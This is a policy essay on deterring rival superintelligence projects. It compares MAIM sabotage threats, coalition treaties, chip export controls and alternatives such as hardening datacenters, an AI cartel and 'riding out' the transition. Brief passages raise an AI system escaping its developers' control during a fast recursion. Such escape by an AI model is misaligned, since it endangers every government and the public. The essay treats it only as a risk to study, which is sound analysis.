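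Governments are more willing to sign treaties that commit them to less. White & Case's *Ukraine Security Guarantees Policy Planning Paper* (2026), from an international law firm, examines two treaties that the United States signed in the 1950s, one with Australia and New Zealand and the other covering Southeast Asia. They essentially require members to consult, and to act only if the attack on their partner endangers their own peace and safety. A member may therefore lawfully decide not to send military help. Reluctant governments might accept such terms in an AI coalition, but the rival could also see that members need not help. Members could easily free-ride by attending the consultations and then doing nothing.

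All these clauses are written for the victims of an attack. If a coalition sabotaged a rival's datacenter and the rival retaliated, any member that wanted a way out could argue that the rival was only responding. To prevent this, the pledge would have to explicitly cover retaliation for the coalition's own sabotage. By making such a pledge, the members would announce that they might commit sabotage, which would suit an open deterrent but not a secret operation.

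### Starting with chips

Governments could put off the most dangerous commitments by first denying the rival advanced chips and the machines that make them. An export ban can be lifted quickly and is unlikely to provoke a war. The risk of entrapment is therefore fairly low, although China's retaliatory restrictions on gallium and germanium exports show that it is not zero.

A complete ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China would hurt coalition members very unevenly. The Netherlands would lose far more than Denmark, because China accounted for about 36% of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2024. These losses are financial, so it would be practical to compensate members for them. Free-riding would take the form of smuggling and sales by companies in countries outside the coalition. A member that enforced the ban despite large losses would give China some evidence that it might accept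 other kinds of losses later.

But an export ban couldn't stop a recursion on chips the rival already had, and the rival might conclude that the coalition would go no further than export controls. If the members imposed a complete ban before the rival crossed any red line, they would also have fewer rewards to offer it for holding back. It would probably be better to restrict some exports early and hold further restrictions in reserve.

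Chips can also help a coalition recruit members. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that large groups often need to give their members private benefits to overcome free-riding. A coalition can't limit protection from a rogue superintelligence to members who have contributed, but it can reserve chips for them.

### What MIRI's draft treaty asks of its members

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses chips in this way. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Members could keep large clusters of AI chips if the clusters were monitored, while non-members usually couldn't buy the chips. The United States and China would lead the coalition, so the two states most likely to threaten each other under MAIM would enforce the same rules.

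The draft places most of the enforcement risk on whichever state decides to act. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it. Except in an emergency, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It has to publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or punish the attacker. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews the attack and can respond if it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

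These rules divide the blame for an attack better than the danger. Under the article on attacks, the acting state gets no compensation and no promise of help if the target retaliates. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against countries outside the treaty, so a government could meet the obligation by not interfering. The draft also encourages, but does not require, members to help detect dangerous projects in those countries.

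Allies would therefore face little risk of being forced into an attack, but they could easily free-ride. In the invented example, the leader would still face 50 units of harm from retaliation for a gain of 30, so it would not act. Under the draft, the leader might still act in two cases. First, if both superpowers belong, the target will usually be a much weaker country, whose retaliation might do 10 units of harm instead of 50. Second, if the leader believes, as MIRI does, that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, it will value success at far more than 30. A state convinced of that might act alone, much as Olson and Zeckhauser's large country pays the full cost itself.

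The hardest case is a violation by one of the superpowers. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the executive council, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. Another member could still attack without the council's approval. The offender would have promised in advance not to retaliate, but the attacker would be unwise to rely on that promise.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, especially the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany. Unlike NATO, which exists to deter an attack, such coalitions form to defeat a threat and last only as long as the threat does. The comparison makes it more plausible that the United States and China could cooperate if both were frightened enough. But although a common fear of Germany held the wartime alliance together, its members did not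 share the danger evenly. The United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion worth of supplies, while around 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, and Stalin complained for nearly three years that his allies were slow to invade France.

### Could smaller powers carry out the threat themselves?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that could begin without either superpower. Its premise is that without one, a country unable to win the AI race has to attach itself to a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services. They would agree in advance on a penalty for crossing each red line, with penalties rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent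 to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

All the members would impose each penalty at the same moment, to spread any retaliation among them. This addresses free-riding, because a member that hesitated would be breaking a specific obligation. The arrangement would also make economic threats more credible than a promise to meet and discuss the matter would. But acting together spreads responsibility more reliably than retaliation, because the United States could threaten one member with tariffs and offer another an exemption, much as the rival does in the example. Heavy penalties for leaving the agreement might help the coalition resist, though they would also make some governments reluctant to join.

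The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population, so that early members would not have to confront a superpower almost alone. The population requirement may be harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India, or several other large countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Many of these have less advanced AI industries to protect, and their governments might reasonably ask to be paid for accepting American or Chinese retaliation.

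The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that extends MAIM to many states, would give smaller countries more direct power to stop a project. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few monitored sites. The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules, and a large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computing power themselves. That threshold is a compromise between letting the most nervous state decide alone and requiring every member to agree that a rival has crossed the line.

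If three of ten members can vote to shut down a project and the ballot is secret, the target may not know which governments to blame. This might protect small countries from retaliation, although the target could still punish whichever members it suspected. The secret ballot is an inference from the voting rule and is not part of the published plan.

The protection would disappear if switches and restrictions failed, because states with the necessary weapons could then strike the datacenters on their own authority. Under the strategy, France and Britain would help start the arrangement, partly because their nuclear arsenals would discourage a devastating response. That may be a good reason for France to expect restraint, but it is less reassuring for a member without nuclear weapons, such as Belgium. If Belgium supported a French strike, or merely hosted part of the operation, it could become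 the easier target for retaliation. Before agreeing, it would have good reason to ask France for an explicit defence pledge.

Smaller powers could also decide that restraining the United States is too dangerous. In an essay on how middle powers can avoid being left behind, the research organisation Forethought advises liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help Washington beat China and to use Washington's need for them as leverage. An ally that followed this advice would bargain over what it received for helping an American-led coalition. In the invented example, four allies bargaining together could take nearly all of the leader's 4 units of gain, or about one more unit each, before it lost interest in attacking. They might do better by asking for guaranteed access to American AI, which could be worth more to them than what the United States would give up by providing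 it.

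## Do the alternatives to sabotage threats carry less risk?

Critics of MAIM have proposed several other ways for rival states to get through the development of superintelligence without a war. To improve on MAIM where it is weak, a proposal would have to be more credible to the other side, give states less reason to act first, make any clash easier to limit, and require less of allies.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

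In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a state that fears an attack on its AI projects can respond. It can protect them so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rival so that the rival has less reason to attack.

Protection is credible because the defences are in place before any crisis and do not depend on a promise. Most of them add little to a state's power to attack others. But the state must spend money and slow its research in advance, and an attacker can target whatever is still unprotected. Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters only if the attempt is expensive. If a hack costs $1 million and stopping the project is worth $1 billion to the attacker, even a 2% chance of success makes the hack worth trying.

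Mueller also counts preemptive attacks on the rival's weapons as protection. These fail the second test, and he warns that they could trigger a major war.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple the leader's. The leader then has to threaten something more valuable, which makes the conflict harder to limit. Mueller notes that a state could make such threats more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Hendrycks instead advises building datacenters in remote places, because he wants sabotage to be safe enough that a government might carry it out.

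Reassurance is the least provocative strategy. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks China's leaders might feel the same desperation if they were about to lose the race decisively. A rival with something to gain from peace is less likely to gamble. The country in the lead could offer technology exchanges or joint development, ideally as continuing benefits that it could withdraw if the rival misbehaved. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing if the allies involved seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. Those allies would need real influence over the project, which Washington might not want to give them.

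States will probably mix the three strategies, but Mueller warns that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines protection and reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also learn as much as possible about AI programmes elsewhere, avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society much harder to damage. He considers this last measure, resilience, the most important. It includes dispersing and defending datacenters, protecting power grids, training the public and preparing essential services to keep working after an attack.

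The promise is the hardest part to believe. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for it to be enough, and treats it as a base for further measures. In Root's single-round game, a promise would not remove either side's reason to sabotage the other. Resilience could weaken that reason by making sabotage less useful, so the promise becomes more believable as defences improve.

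If the two countries are roughly level and content with parity, neither has much reason to act first, and the arrangement could be calm. But if each wants a small lead to be safe, they are racing, and Mazarr does want the United States to keep investing so that nobody gains a significant lead over it.

Under the alternatives, a clash would probably be easier to limit than under MAIM, because nobody would be planning to attack an AI project merely for making progress. Mazarr expects the main dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. Better hospitals and more secure power grids would help no matter who was to blame. MAIM's threats would do little to stop a terrorist, though the paper that proposed MAIM includes other measures for that.

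His essay is about two superpowers, so its implications for allies have to be inferred. Allies would be less likely to be drawn into a war by American sabotage, but they would have to protect their own datacenters. An ally that couldn't afford this might become the easiest target. The strategy also keeps many ways to retaliate after an attack, so allies could still be drawn into a war that China started.

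### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to AI in their April 2026 strategy, AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders as many options as possible.

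*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, describes plans for a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch rivals and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures. According to the review, the RAND authors call the cost relatively low. The review is unverified, so the details are uncertain, but its objections can be judged on their merits.

The reviewer thinks the RAND authors contradict themselves by doubting that a state can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expecting it to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. One reasonable reply is that physical weapons are easier to detect. A country has to build and test a missile defence, and satellites may see this work, whereas AI can do AI research on its own inside an ordinary datacenter. This reply is much weaker for cyberweapons, which a state can develop and use in secret.

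The reviewer's objection about speed is more serious, because riding out the transition works only if AI doesn't speed up the rival's weapons programme much more than the American response. Suppose the United States needs 18 months to counter each new weapon. If its rival fields one every three years, the United States is exposed half the time. If the rival fields one every six months, the United States always faces about three weapons it cannot yet counter.

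On the four tests, the strategy is believable because it consists mostly of visible preparations. It would also help limit a conflict, since a government that can absorb an attack has time to find out who was responsible. The danger of early action comes while the defences are being built, when Beijing might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance, which is the reviewer's third objection.

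Allies could host spare capacity, which Mueller lists among the ways to make AI more resilient. But more countries would then have an American datacenter that China might attack. Each site would be less important and so should be a less attractive target, though that might not reassure host governments much.

### Fortify and threaten massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide its progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and "isn't obviously riskier" than a version of MAIM that lacks strong coordination about red lines and escalation. That version is weaker than the negotiated one Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

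Because the threat is so disproportionate, a rival could test it by sabotaging one training run. The president would then have to either start a large war over some lost computing time or reveal that the threat was empty. Khoja, commenting on their essay, called all-out threats "effective hardening", because fear of retaliation can protect a datacenter much as concrete does. A government can announce a threat in a day, but because an announcement takes so little effort, rivals can doubt it more easily than they can doubt a physical defense.

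This policy gives a rival a stronger reason to attack early than any other alternative does. The rival would see that the United States still hoped to win outright, that its progress was hidden, and that sabotage would soon be much harder. A clash would also be harder to limit, because the policy rules out a small response.

Allies would need to know whether the commitment covered American datacenters on their territory. If it did, a hack in Norway could start a war between the United States and China. Otherwise, China could test American resolve in Norway at little risk.

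### Drawing the line at chips

Abecassis's MIRI essay keeps deterrence but would move the red line to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. A line at automated AI research leaves very little distance between permitted work, such as autonomous software development, and a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Chip factories and large datacenters take years to build and are much easier to watch than AI research.

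The change would extend deterrence from a late stage in AI development to advanced AI altogether. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. Agreement would be harder to reach because governments would have to give up computing power they could have used for medicine or ordinary business.

An early red line makes the threat more believable because the deterring state could see a violation and would have time to respond. But the state would also have less reason to risk a war, which makes the threat less believable. A half-built datacenter is weak evidence of a bid for dominance and may be meant for ordinary uses such as banking. The extra time would reduce the pressure to strike at once and let the state try sanctions or export controls first, so a dispute would be easier to contain. However, a country that expected the limits might rush to stockpile chips before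 they took effect.

The limit would not stay useful forever. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, better algorithms and hardware, including progress in training AI across many sites, will eventually make very large datacenters unnecessary for dangerous progress. If a dangerous project needed 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would need 12,500 after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make it apply to more harmless datacenters.

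Allies that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment would have a large part in enforcing this version and would bear much of the loss in trade.

### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to see code and data that governments and companies want to keep secret. They propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable. Military AI might need special chips, separate networks or a verifiable digital mark.

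They give the example of long-range rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in remote underground silos but still launching satellites from above-ground sites, so the two were easy to tell apart. Military planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and the clearer distinction was a side effect.

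The cartel would enforce its rules mainly by controlling access to markets and technology. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. American chemical firms, for example, risked losing $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of exclusion is believable because members would lose fairly little by carrying it out, and doing so is unlikely to start a war or tempt anyone to strike first.

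Allies would have to follow the cartel's standards to obtain advanced military AI or security guarantees. They might resent rules they had little part in writing, but they would not have to join an attack. Vaynman and Volpe compare the cartel with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restricted nuclear exports to India until granting it an exemption in 2008.

The cartel is probably the safest proposal on the four tests, but it doesn't solve the problem MAIM is meant to solve. An intelligence recursion could happen at a civilian company with no military customers. Its systems would be correctly labelled as civilian, but China would still have reason to fear them. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Any secret lead would also have to be short and of limited value. Their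 proposal carries less risk partly because they assume the most dangerous case will not arise.

### Would racing be safer?

Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout would both let AI development continue, so many of the dangers of a race could remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing would be in a state's interest even if AGI might bring a decisive advantage. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually have in mind, then change two payoffs. They lower the value of both states racing, because that would increase the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone, because a decisive advantage may be hard to achieve.

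| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

(The numbers show the state's own payoff. Only their order matters.)

With the new payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But it never loses by racing either, so it should still race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They also leave out of the payoff table the possibility that human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival. If the outcome where both states race were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be the better choice.

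They grant that deterrence through sabotage raises the risk of military escalation. That risk could be especially high if better cybersecurity left missiles as the only way to stop a project. But they argue that racing also raises the risk of escalation, because it leaves less time to calm crises and gives states a reason to attack before a rival gets ahead. They do not claim to know which is riskier.

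They see deterrence as a temporary measure worth considering, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent. It might allow more time for safety research, but years of confrontation could also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over their adversaries. They prefer international agreements with verification and strong penalties for cheating. Such agreements would still require some threats, since somebody has to impose the penalties.

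### Should datacenters be protected or left exposed?

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure, including datacenters, to survive an attack, but under MAIM it has to stay vulnerable to one.

An invented example shows when each policy is safer. A state suspects that a rival's project will make the rival dominant, a loss of 100 units for the state, but the state won't know for certain until next year. Sabotage has a 60% chance of working while the project is exposed, and any sabotage carries an expected loss of 15 units because it might lead to war. The state should wait, because it can still attack next year if its fears prove correct.

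Now suppose the rival starts hardening its datacenters, which will reduce the chance of successful sabotage to 10% by next year. An attack then would avert only 10 units of expected loss, less than the attack's cost of 15, so the state must attack now or give up the option. Attacking now is worthwhile if the state puts the chance of dominance above 25%, since at 25% the attack would avert 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 15 units of expected loss.

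| State's estimate that the project will bring dominance | Chance of attack if the project stays exposed | Chance of attack if the rival starts hardening it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20%, next year | 0% |
| 30% | 30%, next year | 100%, now |

Hardening prevents an attack if the state is only mildly worried, but causes one if it is slightly more worried. This supports Mazarr's argument as long as governments doubt that AI will bring sudden dominance, and supports MAIM once they start to expect it. It also suggests that a country that is going to harden should do so early, before its rivals become frightened.

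The example assumes that the state will learn the truth in time, which favours exposure. If the state might miss a recursion, waiting is less attractive even when the project is exposed. The example also leaves out other attackers, such as terrorists.

Leaving American AI exposed might be difficult. Mueller notes that the industry is large, has many duplicated parts and belongs mostly to several private companies. To keep it vulnerable, a government would have to stop those companies from taking sensible precautions. He also thinks companies may resist paying for more resilience, so neither policy would be easy to impose.

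Much of what Mazarr recommends, such as protecting hospitals and power grids, would not stop a rival from disabling an AI project. States could therefore compromise by protecting such infrastructure and improving their ability to trace attacks, while leaving the few largest AI sites exposed. But a recursion needs computing power to run thousands of AI researchers, and datacenters that normally serve customers could provide it. If companies dispersed and hardened those datacenters, they might protect a recursion without intending to.

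Hardening datacenters also carries a risk, because if a developer lost control of an AI system inside one, other governments would find it harder to shut the system down. Mazarr's resilience programme includes better control of AI, which would make such an accident less likely but would not make it easier for outsiders to stop.

### Gradual or sudden advantage?

Whether hardening is safe depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage. A rival can tolerate a protected project if it has years to respond, but may not if it has only weeks.

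In support of the gradual view, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might dominate today's systems without dominating slightly weaker ones. In their example, a country might need level 30 AI to dominate a rival still at level 15. Rivals can also steal models or learn from their outputs, and catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier. Vaynman and Volpe point to DeepSeek's progress despite American chip restrictions.

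A lead in software also takes time to become military power. Mazarr notes that scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. He adds that some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complex for greater intelligence to produce steady gains. Mueller expects major economies and militaries to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Fearon argues that even then, a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion on vital matters by threatening limited nuclear use.

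The case for a sudden advantage depends mainly on the intelligence recursion. If AI normally advances two levels a year, a six-month lead is worth one level. If a recursion raised the pace to 20 levels a year, the same lead would be worth ten. Khoja makes this argument in his comment on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney. The anonymous *Analytical Evaluation Report* applies it to Rideout and warns that a country might survive the transition but no longer be able to catch up.

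Some analysts at RAND also expect less time to adapt than the gradual view allows. The summary of the essay "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI" on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page says the United States and its rivals may need to build a security architecture in advance. This supports preparing early but doesn't show that one country would gain a decisive lead.

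The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude has risen steeply, which suggests that automation can spread quickly. But the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so its gains from automation seem to have been limited so far.

Another reason to doubt sudden dominance, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that a very fast recursion would increase the risk that nobody controlled the resulting system. This weakens the case for racing, but it wouldn't reassure a rival government, because an uncontrolled system would threaten that government too.

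The gradual view is less convincing for allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan or Norway, because a much smaller lead might make them vulnerable. So an ally could reasonably worry more than the United States about the same Chinese project, and be more reluctant to see it hardened.

Governments may have to choose a policy before the evidence improves, and a false belief that AGI will bring sudden dominance could still lead to war. Mueller recommends that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military power. He admits that the American government has little influence over such exaggeration compared with AI companies, which have strong reasons to promise investors extraordinary results.
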